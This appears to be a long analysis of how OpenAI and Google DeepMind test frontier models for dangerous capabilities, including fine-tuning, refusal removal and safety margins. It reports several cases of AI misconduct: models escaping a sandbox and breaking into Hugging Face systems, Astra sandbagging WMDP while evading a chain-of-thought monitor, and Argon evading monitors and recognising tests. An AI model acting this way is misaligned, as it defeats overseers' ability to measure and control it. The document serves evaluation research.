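None of the twelve entries in OpenAI's changelog mentions testing fine-tuned models. In the entry on elicitation, OpenAI says that it is providing "more detail" and will consider a range of techniques to approximate the high end of what attackers could do. Someone who read only that entry would probably think the rule had become clearer or stricter.

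OpenAI disclosed some other reductions: it gave safety drills a lower priority and decided to handle persuasion outside the framework. It listed these as "key changes", so it may have left out minor ones, but testing fine-tuned versions had been an important part of how it planned to find the worst case.

In Version 2 of the framework, OpenAI no longer promises to train closed models in the dangerous subject before testing them. Version 2 still provides for fine-tuning, at least as an example, when OpenAI releases a model's weights. Making a model that rarely refuses will also often take some fine-tuning.

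OpenAI may have changed the rule for a practical reason. It explained in version 2 that it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up. Preparing a specially trained version for each category before every release would be slow and expensive. However, OpenAI didn't list the change or give any reason for it.

### Do closed models need fine-tuned tests?

The best defense of the new rule is that customers can't freely retrain a closed model, because the weights stay on OpenAI's servers. Testing a version with extra training in virology would show what someone could do with a model that no customer will ever have. If OpenAI chose its safeguards based on that test, it might restrict a model that is harmless in practice. The work would also take researchers away from testing the jailbreaks that customers try.

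This defense is weaker when a developer sells fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads training examples, and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them. The developer can inspect the examples and refuse the job, so the customer has less freedom than someone who stole the weights, but the result is still a model with different weights. In version 2, OpenAI names enabling fine-tuning as a change that may make an earlier assessment out of date, and suggests reserving fine-tuning access for trusted users. Section 3.1 ties elicitation to expected access, so it probably means that testers should try whatever fine-tuning the service allows, even though OpenAI mentions only the release of weights.

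Theft is a more serious problem for the defense. Someone who steals the weights can retrain them freely, but theft isn't part of the access a developer expects to give. In the beta, OpenAI intended to include fine-tuned versions in the pre-mitigation score, which it used to decide how well to protect the weights. In version 2, a rating of High still requires stronger security, but OpenAI can rate a closed model without considering what a thief would gain by retraining it. A model could therefore fall just short of High, receive weaker protection, and become dangerous once a thief retrained it.

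This gap matters most for models close to a threshold, and OpenAI can narrow it by being cautious. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that scores on hacking challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. The company responded by planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. A developer that applies the safeguards early doesn't need to know as precisely how much fine-tuning would add to a model's capabilities.

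The defense doesn't work for AI self-improvement, one of the framework's three categories. A model reaches High in this category if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. The users are OpenAI's own staff, who have the weights and can fine-tune the model on the company's code. A test without such fine-tuning may underestimate how much the model could help them.

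Fine-tuning can also be a useful measurement even if no attacker could fine-tune the model. If a short training run raises a score sharply, the model probably had much of the ability already, and someone may later bring it out with a better prompt. OpenAI accepts in version 2 of the framework that elicitation keeps improving after a test. Testing a fine-tuned model would give OpenAI some idea of how much improvement to expect.

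### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and classified it as Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. In the system card, OpenAI says its elicitation included scaffolding and prompting. It mentions fine-tuning only as one of the things that could elicit more capability than its tests did, and it doesn't describe training any version of Astra in a dangerous subject for the capability tests.

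To account for refusals, the last column of the biology results counts them as correct answers for the High tests and gives a helpful-only model's score for the Critical tests.

| Test | Level | Indicative threshold | Ordinary model | Adjusted for refusals, or helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | High | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing published lab protocols | High | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
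| Tacit laboratory knowledge | High | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing unpublished lab protocols | High | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Effects of changes to a human protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Cell entry by bat coronaviruses | Critical | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Mutations in evolving bacterial viruses and plasmids (lower is better) | Critical | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

For the High tests, OpenAI used a model that often refused and corrected the scores afterwards. This differs slightly from the method in section 3.1, which calls for a version that hardly refuses, but the correction is the same cautious one that OpenAI used for GPT-Rosalind-6. It changed the result on only one test. Astra was above the threshold on virology and unpublished protocols anyway, and below it on published protocols, so the correction raised the number of tests passed from two to three.

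The Critical tests measure skills that an expert might need to design a new pathogen. In the protein test, the model receives laboratory results for about half of a set of 411 variants and predicts the rest. In the coronavirus test, it ranks how well three newly studied bat viruses enter cells through a protein found in 35 mammals. Refusals evidently didn't lower the scores much, because the helpful-only model did slightly better on two of the three tests and slightly worse on the third.

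Astra came closer to the indicative threshold on another Critical test, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. The test involved predicting whether altered versions of a virus's shell would assemble properly. OpenAI calls its Critical thresholds preliminary, and it set those for three of the four tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

These results are good evidence of what an expert could do with Astra through prompts and tools. They are weaker evidence of what a laboratory could do with stolen weights and its own data, because the tests involve predicting experimental results, and training on more of those results might well improve the predictions. OpenAI's finding that Astra is below Critical in biology therefore depends partly on nobody stealing the weights.

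OpenAI also found a fault in an older test that it was about to retire. The model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, but the testers didn't tell it that each set had exactly one right answer. OpenAI found in the transcripts that some earlier checkpoints had worked this out from a variable name containing "single_true". Both the ordinary and helpful-only versions of Astra scored 0%, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.6%. Because Astra is generally stronger, its drop to zero is a reason to suspect the test or the elicitation before concluding that it lacks the skill.

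OpenAI also gave an outside tester, SecureBio, a helpful-only checkpoint of Astra, a version without refusals, which SecureBio tested with the production filters off. On a task that involved reproducing biological AI models from published papers, the checkpoint reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, OpenAI gave SecureBio the "railfree" variant of GPT-6.2 Astra described earlier. OpenAI kept GPT-6.2 Astra at High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity.

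Elicitation matters more for the verdict on self-improvement, because Astra stayed below High. In one test, Astra had to find the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments. Experienced researchers had taken hours or days to fix these bugs. Astra scored 78.05%, below the indicative threshold. OpenAI doesn't report results from a version fine-tuned for this kind of work, although its researchers could make one.

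OpenAI also checked how easily Astra could hide its abilities. When told to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both complied, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then told the models to avoid detection too. A monitor that read their chains of thought caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to underperform in secret.

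Astra was following instructions in this experiment, so the result is not evidence that it sandbagged in the biology tests. But the result does make reading transcripts a less useful check on low scores. In version 2, OpenAI proposed either finding an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or using a cautious upper estimate of the model's real score. Fine-tuning on correct answers is an obvious candidate for the first approach, since it directly discourages deliberate mistakes.

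### The Critical finding in cybersecurity

On August 7, 2026, about four weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. No earlier OpenAI model had exceeded High. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

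OpenAI began to strengthen its safeguards before it was certain. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and monitored every use of Astra as an agent. By September 1 it had gathered more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the conclusion.

Some of that evidence came from tests on a widely used browser and operating system. Astra ran at its highest reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. Human experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, although the experts found that the build it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also broke into the kernel, the core of the operating system, within 12 hours.

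These tests followed the settings in section 3.1 and used OpenAI's standard coding-agent software as the scaffolding. OpenAI's account of the cyber tests doesn't mention a version of the model without refusals. OpenAI didn't need one for a positive verdict, because a test result is a lower bound on the model's ability. Success is enough to show that the ability exists, and fine-tuning could only have made the result stronger.

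Irregular, an outside security company, obtained less conclusive results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hacking challenges based on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular and OpenAI used different targets, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of elicitation. A developer with only Irregular's results would still have had a weaker case for rating Astra Critical.

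Astra did better on Irregular's other tests, which OpenAI also describes in the system card. It solved nine of ten long attack tasks at least once, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its average success rate was 59%. This gap shows how much a result can depend on the number of attempts testers allow. In another set, Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges, with an average success rate of 100% in finding and exploiting flaws and in simulated network attacks, but only 52% in evasion.

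Testing a model with reduced safeguards can be dangerous. During internal cyber tests that summer, OpenAI's models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models had reduced safeguards "to allow for full testing of cyber risks", and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Fine-tuning a model for hacking could make it even more dangerous, so a developer that does this for a cyber test also needs a more secure place to run the test.

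### The promised rewrite

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment. It had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way.

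The plans concerned monitoring, alignment and security. OpenAI didn't say whether it would change its rule on elicitation or restore its promise to test model versions fine-tuned for misuse.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. In May, it issued a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice, but OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes how OpenAI contains models during research, tests their alignment before internal use and protects against misuse after release.

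Section 3.1 of version 2 therefore appears to be OpenAI's current rule on elicitation. When OpenAI published version 2 in April 2025, it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but it assessed and released Astra under that version.

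## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and outside comparisons of the three

Google's current framework has no instruction for testers to fine-tune a model or to use a version that doesn't refuse requests. Google relies more on a safety margin. It sets a warning line a little below each critical threshold and looks more closely at any model that crosses the line. A wide enough margin can make up for some missed ability, but the framework gives no figure for the margin's width.

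### What the framework asks of testers

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, followed by version 2.0 in February 2025, version 3.0 in September 2025 and version 3.1 in April 2026. Version 3.1 was still the newest in late September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026), and Google used its thresholds in a safety report the following month.

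The framework's list of dangers has changed between versions. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, Google then added deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Version 3.0 added a threshold for large-scale manipulation. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presents this as a way to put earlier research on manipulation into practice.

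Google calls a capability threshold a "critical capability level". Version 3.1 has five: one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation, and two for AI research. It also has two "tracked capability levels", lower thresholds for significant but less severe harm. One concerns weapons, and the other concerns models that could get around basic human oversight.

Google's weapons threshold covers help to "low to medium resourced actors" that would be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Anthropic had a higher threshold for expert teams or state programs in CBRN-4, and OpenAI has one in Critical. Google has none, so it has less need to test what training on laboratory data would add. But "medium resourced" is vague and might include a group with a few engineers who know how to fine-tune a model.

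Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers elicitation in a single sentence. In version 3.0 (2025), testers "seek to equip the model with appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations", so that the tests have a better chance of covering the systems people will build with the model. In version 3.1 (2026), they "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations".

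Inference compute is the computation a model uses while it works on an answer, and more of it lets the model reason for longer or make more attempts. Google also now ties its choice of methods to the threats it has identified for each threshold. Both changes are improvements, since testing hacking ability may require long runs with many tools and testing manipulation may require long conversations.

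Versions 3.0 and 3.1 of the framework mention fine-tuning only as a safeguard ("safety fine-tuning"), not as a test method. Neither names a helpful-only model or any other variant without refusals. The phrase "other augmentations" is broad enough to include fine-tuning, but a team could follow the framework without ever trying it.

There is a good argument that Google's definitions nonetheless require a test without refusals. Google defines its critical levels by what a model could do "absent mitigation measures", and it counts safety training as a mitigation. If refusals lower a model's score, the score no longer measures the ability the threshold describes. But Google doesn't state this conclusion, and unlike OpenAI, it sets no standard for refusals that somebody could check against test records.

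Under Google's framework, if the assessment finds that a model has reached no critical or tracked level, Google treats its risk as acceptable for further development and release. The framework then requires no additional safeguards for the dangers assessed, although Google may apply some anyway. Google may skip the full assessment before a small private release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its internal reviewers accept the remaining risk.

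### How the warning line works

Google begins with threat modeling, in which its staff work out how a model could contribute to severe harm. They define the critical level as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so. They then design "early warning evaluations" for those scenarios to judge how close a model is to that level.

Google sets an alert threshold slightly below the critical level. If a model crosses it, a later model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google then studies how close the model is to that level, brings in internal and external experts "as needed", and prepares a response plan. Most plans will include stronger security and safeguards against misuse.

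The notation from earlier shows what the margin can and cannot cover. Suppose that a critical level corresponds to a score of θ on some test, and that Google places the alert threshold b points lower, at θ − b. The tested score is L(m). Let u be the ability that testers missed, so that u = C(m) − L(m), and let g be the gain in ability before the next assessment. By then, ability may have risen to

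L(m) + u + g.

A model that stayed below the alert threshold has L(m) < θ − b. It is sure to remain below the critical level as long as

u + g ≤ b.

In a hypothetical test, the critical level is 70 and the alert threshold is 55, a margin of 15 points. A model scores 54, and progress adds 10 points before the next assessment, so the margin leaves room for 5 points of missed ability. If refusals had lowered the model's score by 12 points, its ability would reach 76 and pass the critical level without triggering an alert. Had the testers removed the refusals, the model would have scored 66 in the first assessment and triggered the alert.

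Google sets its alert threshold below the critical capability level so that a model doesn't unexpectedly reach that level between assessments. It says it may test more often or move the threshold if models improve too quickly. It doesn't say how much of this margin is meant to cover ability that testers fail to detect. If they miss a lot, less of the margin is left for progress between assessments.

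Real thresholds can't be placed precisely on a scale like this, because nobody can say exactly which score on a biology test corresponds to severe harm. Google's alert thresholds may also draw on expert judgment as well as scores. This could help if experts notice an ability that a test missed, but it makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a model has reached an alert threshold, or how far that threshold is below the critical level. Google's glossary places the alert threshold "marginally earlier" than the critical level.

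After a model crosses an alert threshold, Google's response plan may include a new threshold if Google concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and its risk is acceptable. This can be sensible, because the first threshold may have been too cautious. But if Google raises the threshold based on tests that missed some of the model's ability, it will reduce the safety margin when the model is closer to the critical level than the tests suggested.

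The tracked level for weapons gives some further protection. If testers underestimate a model that has reached the critical level, they may still find that it has reached the tracked level, and Google then has to assess and reduce the remaining risk before releasing it. The requirements are lighter than at the critical level, because Google recommends no particular security level for a model at a tracked level and doesn't require a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

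### Why AI research is an exception

In a note on its AI research thresholds, Google acknowledges that other people "may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than it puts into assessing risk, and concludes that its evaluations have to be conservative. A criminal group may spend months getting a model to help with one attack, while Google's testers have to examine several dangers before a release date.

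Google then makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into that work than it does. Like Anthropic's researchers, its engineers have a strong incentive to get the most out of the models they use, so the methods they try (T in the earlier notation) should be close to the full set E. Google can therefore use its own progress as evidence, alongside formal tests.

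A model reaches the lower of Google DeepMind's two research thresholds if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. A test score could suggest that a model might have this effect, but only a record of actual progress could show that it had. Anthropic's current research threshold also relies partly on measured acceleration.

According to the contents list of Google's report on its newest major model, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish. Models were automating some parts of the work, but people were still involved.

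As at Anthropic, such evidence arrives late. Google's engineers may need months to adapt their work to a new model, and until they do, the model's effect will understate its ability, so tests are still needed for early warning. Google's assumption about other groups is more plausible for closed models, which competitors can't freely retrain, than it would be if a rival laboratory stole the weights and had better ideas about how to use them.

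### Open weights and Gemma

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, so anyone can download and retrain them. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the Gemma 4 card April 2, 2026. Google describes the family as lightweight, and it includes specialized models such as CodeGemma and FunctionGemma.

Versions 3.0 and 3.1 both allow Google to publish the weights of a model that has reached a critical level. Before Google releases a model that has reached a misuse threshold, its safeguards against misuse must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and its protection of the weights must be adequate. Google can meet the second condition by applying the recommended security, judging that some other level of security is enough, or deciding that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks.

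The open-release clause therefore removes the obligation to keep the weights secure, but not the condition on misuse. That condition is hard to meet with refusals, since Google acknowledges that people may remove a model's safeguards once they have the weights. Google would have to rely on other considerations. It might argue that one more open model may add little risk because similarly capable models with weak safeguards were already available. The weakness of this argument is that every developer can make it by pointing to the model released before its own.

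Google doesn't define the benefits or explain how it would weigh them against severe harm. Google makes the assessment itself, and the clause doesn't require outside review.

The clause may never apply to a small Gemma model, because it covers only models that have reached a threshold. Google defines a frontier model as one whose general abilities are near or above those of its other models, so a small model may not count as one. Google "may" run a shorter check on models below the frontier to decide whether they need a full assessment.

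How Google concludes that a model is below the thresholds matters more for Gemma. Google's framework has no counterpart to OpenAI's example of fine-tuning a model before releasing its weights. Its sentence on elicitation does refer to systems that people will probably make with the model, which for an open model plainly include fine-tuned versions. A careful tester could take that sentence as a reason to fine-tune Gemma first, but Google leaves the decision to the tester.

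### What Google has tested

Google's models began to cross alert thresholds in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, reports in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but did not reach the critical level.

Google used two kinds of cyber test. It used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system built for the purpose and finds a hidden piece of text, to test how well the model could work by itself. These ranged from undergraduate exercises to problems for professionals. It tested how much the model could help an attacker with eight challenges covering reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and avoiding detection. Gemini 2.5 Pro's alert concerned the threshold for helping attackers.

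According to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold, but Google found that neither had reached the critical level. After three Pro models in a row had crossed the alert threshold, another crossing would tell Google little about how close the next model was to the critical level, and the verdict depended on the follow-up analysis. That analysis is sensitive to elicitation, because Google has to show that a model already near the critical level is still below it.

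In October 2026 Google took a more cautious position on Gemini 4 Argon. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's conclusion that it could not rule out the "unmitigated model approaching" the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons and the tracked level for stealth. Google said it had added safeguards in response.

The word "approaching" makes this verdict unclear. A model that has crossed an alert threshold is already approaching the critical level, as Gemini 3.1 Pro was in cybersecurity. Mowshowitz took Google to mean that Argon might have crossed key thresholds. He also complained that the table of thresholds was confusing and that he often couldn't tell what the reported scores meant.

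"Unmitigated" is also ambiguous. It could mean a model without refusal training, or the ordinary model with its external filters switched off. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed how differently two such versions can behave.

Google's Argon report has a general section on elicitation and separate sections on elicitation for cybersecurity and manipulation. Together they take up about three of its 217 pages. The biology chapter has a section on whether the model recognized tests and deliberately underperformed. Google reports its safeguard tests, including how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, separately from its capability tests. This resembles the division between capabilities and safeguards that OpenAI adopted in 2025.

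Google also has at least one version of Argon with fewer restrictions. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* quotes the company's plan to release it "without cyber guardrails" to trusted defenders and its own teams. Google had trained Argon specifically for cybersecurity defense, so that it could find, confirm and repair flaws in software. Finding and confirming a flaw are also the first steps of an attack, so Google had already trained the model a good deal in a hazardous subject, to make a better product, before any capability test began. The same may not be true of biology.

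Mowshowitz reports that Argon was much more aware of being tested than earlier models, and that the evidence was mixed on how much this affected the results. Argon could often evade a monitor reading its chain of thought when it had reason to, but it then did worse on hard tasks. This is mildly reassuring about monitoring difficult work, but less so about capability tests, because doing worse wouldn't hinder a model that was hiding its abilities.

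Google added safeguards for Argon in cybersecurity and biology, and its framework has no higher level in either subject, so any ability its testers missed matters less at those two thresholds. Missed ability still matters for manipulation and AI research, where Google needs to know whether a future model has reached a critical level.

Outsiders have also asked for more information about specialized versions. In April 2025 Fortune reported that Google said it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, worried that Google might stop publishing separate results for versions fine-tuned for subjects such as coding or cybersecurity. He pointed out that fine-tuned models can behave very differently from the models they were made from.

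### How the three compare

Each company's current framework leaves a different part of the testing to its own judgment.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of effort | "Significant effort" in investigating the case for risk | Everything the assumed adversary could extract | "Appropriate" augmentations, which testers "seek" to apply |
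| Refusals during tests | No specific rule | A negligible rate | No specific rule, though thresholds describe ability without safeguards |
| Fine-tuning for tests | No rule since February 2026 | An example of what to add if OpenAI will release the weights | Not named as a test method |

Of the three companies, OpenAI now has the firmest rule on refusals. Google mentions scaffolding and inference compute, which Anthropic's current testing commitments do not, but Google's commitment, as worded, would be hard to violate.

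METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compares Anthropic's version 2.2, OpenAI's version 2 and Google's version 3.0. Only OpenAI's is still in force. The later changes matter most for Anthropic, which has since dropped its minimum of basic fine-tuning. Google's change from 3.0 to 3.1 was much smaller. METR set out to analyze what the policies had in common, so including a company doesn't mean METR judged its testing good enough.

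Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practices of eight developers with a more demanding standard, the European Union's code of practice for AI. Companies that sign the code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. These methods must minimize both missed abilities and deception by the model, and match what likely attackers could do and how people are expected to use the model.

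The code lists fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools, prompts and extra computation as examples of suitable methods, so a company could presumably leave one out if it had a good reason. But the code requires these methods to match attackers' abilities, and an attacker who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it. Google's sentence is closer to the code's requirement on expected use, although the reference to specific threats in version 3.1 partly covers attackers.

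The institute compared what the companies had reported about particular models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it noted that the cyber tests had flexible length limits and that the biology tests allowed five attempts. Those details are better evidence of a test's quality than a general promise of effort. Comparing frameworks can mislead because a company may test more thoroughly than its policy requires, as Anthropic did with its influence-campaign test of Claude Opus 5.

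Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the April 2026 update an improvement, mainly because of the tracked levels and stronger security. Its main criticisms were that the new governance section was thin and that the framework still relied on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. The elicitation sentence is a clear example of this reliance, because it lets Google decide which augmentations are appropriate and whether its testers have tried hard enough. Google included independent outside testing of Argon in biology, cybersecurity and manipulation, but under version 3.1 it involves outside parties only where it considers this appropriate or another rule requires it.

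## How much fine-tuning changes test results

Fine-tuning raises a test score a lot if the original model refuses the questions or has had little training in following instructions and using tools. It does much less for a model that already answers the questions and uses tools well. Training on the hazardous subject itself brought modest gains in the main public study, which OpenAI ran on its gpt-oss models in 2025. Most of the models in these experiments are much weaker than the ones developers test today, so the direction of the results is more informative than their size.

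### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this "malicious fine-tuning". They trained away the model's refusals and trained it to be better at biology and hacking. They left out AI self-improvement because gpt-oss was far from High in that category and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change this.

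The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, a good reinforcement learning system, data on the dangerous subject and at least $1 million worth of computation. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it a good deal further. The novice in OpenAI's High threshold for biology could do far less. The researchers trained a nearly finished checkpoint of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with the software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

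They compared the results with those of the ordinary gpt-oss, a version changed only so that it no longer refused requests, and OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had found to be below High in both subjects. For biology, they used a helpful-only version of o3. They also tested three rival open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after this training, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

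### Removing refusals

Wallace and colleagues cut gpt-oss's refusal rate to almost zero with a short extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. After they adjusted the training settings, the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Fine-tuning's effect on dangerous-capability scores depended almost entirely on how often the model had refused the test. One biology test asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20% on it, and the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The model overtook the experts during the biology training, which also removed refusals. The researchers attribute the rise partly to the loss of refusals and partly to greater skill in biology.

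Most of the other biology tests use harmless questions, such as why an ordinary laboratory procedure failed, and the safety-trained model rarely refused those. On the hacking tests, gpt-oss never refused, so removing refusals could not raise its score. Refusals also lowered GPT-6 Astra's score much more on some biology tests than on others.

A developer therefore can't correct for refusals with a standard adjustment, such as adding ten points to every score. It has to count the refusals on each test or use a model that doesn't refuse.

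### Teaching instructions and tools

The largest recorded gains come from training a model to follow instructions. Davidson, Denain and colleagues collected published results on techniques that developers apply after a model's main training in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Because a ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a quiz, they converted every improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain.

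Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation C scores 50% with the technique. If the same kind of model would need an amount C′ to score 50% without the technique, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means that the technique improved the score as much as using five times the training computation would have. Most of the techniques studied had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Where fine-tuning was necessary, it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Four of the examples involve teaching a model a subject, or how to follow instructions or use tools.

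| Fine-tuning | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost as a share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT: following instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, over 130 on some other language tests, none on many | About 0.31% |
| Toolformer: using a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% |
| WebGPT: using a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% |
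| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text | About 5 on science and technology tests, over 67 on mathematics tests | About 10% |

The figure for InstructGPT shows how badly tests of a raw pretrained model can underestimate its knowledge. A small amount of fine-tuning improved instruction-following as much as training with 3,900 times the computation, which no developer could afford for that purpose alone. Scores on many other language tests did not improve, which suggests that the fine-tuning mostly uncovered existing ability and added little knowledge.

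These are rough estimates. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and took their numbers from papers written for other purposes. They had little confidence in any single estimate but more in the overall pattern. Many of the figures are lower bounds. Toolformer, for example, beat a model trained with 20 times as much computation, so its gain is at least 20-fold, but nobody tested it against a larger model. A gain on one test also doesn't make the model better in general, as more training computation usually would.

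Teaching a model to follow instructions or use tools fits easily within the 1% limit in Anthropic's first policy. The training on scientific text, the closest of the four to training in a hazardous subject, took about ten times the limit.

Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety margin, which they called a "safety buffer", and their numbers imply that it would have to be large. Anthropic's margin at the time was a factor of six, and ordinary growth between tests could use up a factor of four, leaving a factor of 1.5. A new technique worth a factor of five, found during the same period, would have far exceeded that remainder on the tests it improved. Techniques Anthropic had already applied in its own tests would not count against the margin.

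The gains were much smaller when OpenAI tried similar techniques on gpt-oss two years later. In biology, Wallace and colleagues credit most of the improvement to the model learning to browse the web and to the removal of refusals. In cybersecurity, the trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

Extra computation also did little. The researchers found no improvement on biology questions when they had several copies of the model answer each one and took the most common answer. For hacking, having the model propose several next steps and pick the best helped slightly. Repeating each attempt works better if the attacker can make enough tries. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking problems. That might be practical for someone searching public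 code for flaws on a private computer, but an intruder on a live network would probably be noticed long before then.

The results probably differ because most models in the 2023 survey had received little or no training in following instructions and using tools, whereas gpt-oss had received a great deal before the tests began. A finished commercial model today is more like gpt-oss, while an early checkpoint is more like the models in the survey.

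### Training in the hazardous subject

For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on a mixture of public, internal and machine-written problems, with a web browser available. Part of the training focused on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, because the model was furthest behind human experts at that task, and it was still behind them after training.

The trained model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on the other internal biology tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, the outside biology evaluator, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

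The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open models, though not by much. It was level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek on published protocols, and within the margin of error of all three rivals on the long written answers. It had a clear lead only in troubleshooting unpublished protocols, but the ordinary gpt-oss was also significantly ahead of the rivals there, so subject training doesn't explain that lead.

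The cybersecurity training improved results even less. After the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, it did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where an attacker must link many steps, every model they tested scored zero unless it received hints. They also trained gpt-oss on successful solutions by a forerunner of o3. None of the additional methods they tried for hacking added more than four percentage points.

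Most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, misread the output of its tools, ignored hints, and abandoned promising approaches too early. Training on more examples of hacking didn't fix these problems, and gpt-oss had already been trained extensively on tasks of this sort.

These results are reasonable evidence that OpenAI's verdict on gpt-oss was right at the time. They are less useful as a general estimate of what subject training can do, mostly for reasons the researchers give themselves. Their training data were fairly small, with plenty of cryptography puzzles but no examples of unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolding was simple. They added skill mainly through reinforcement learning, which is better at improving how a model reasons than at teaching it new facts.

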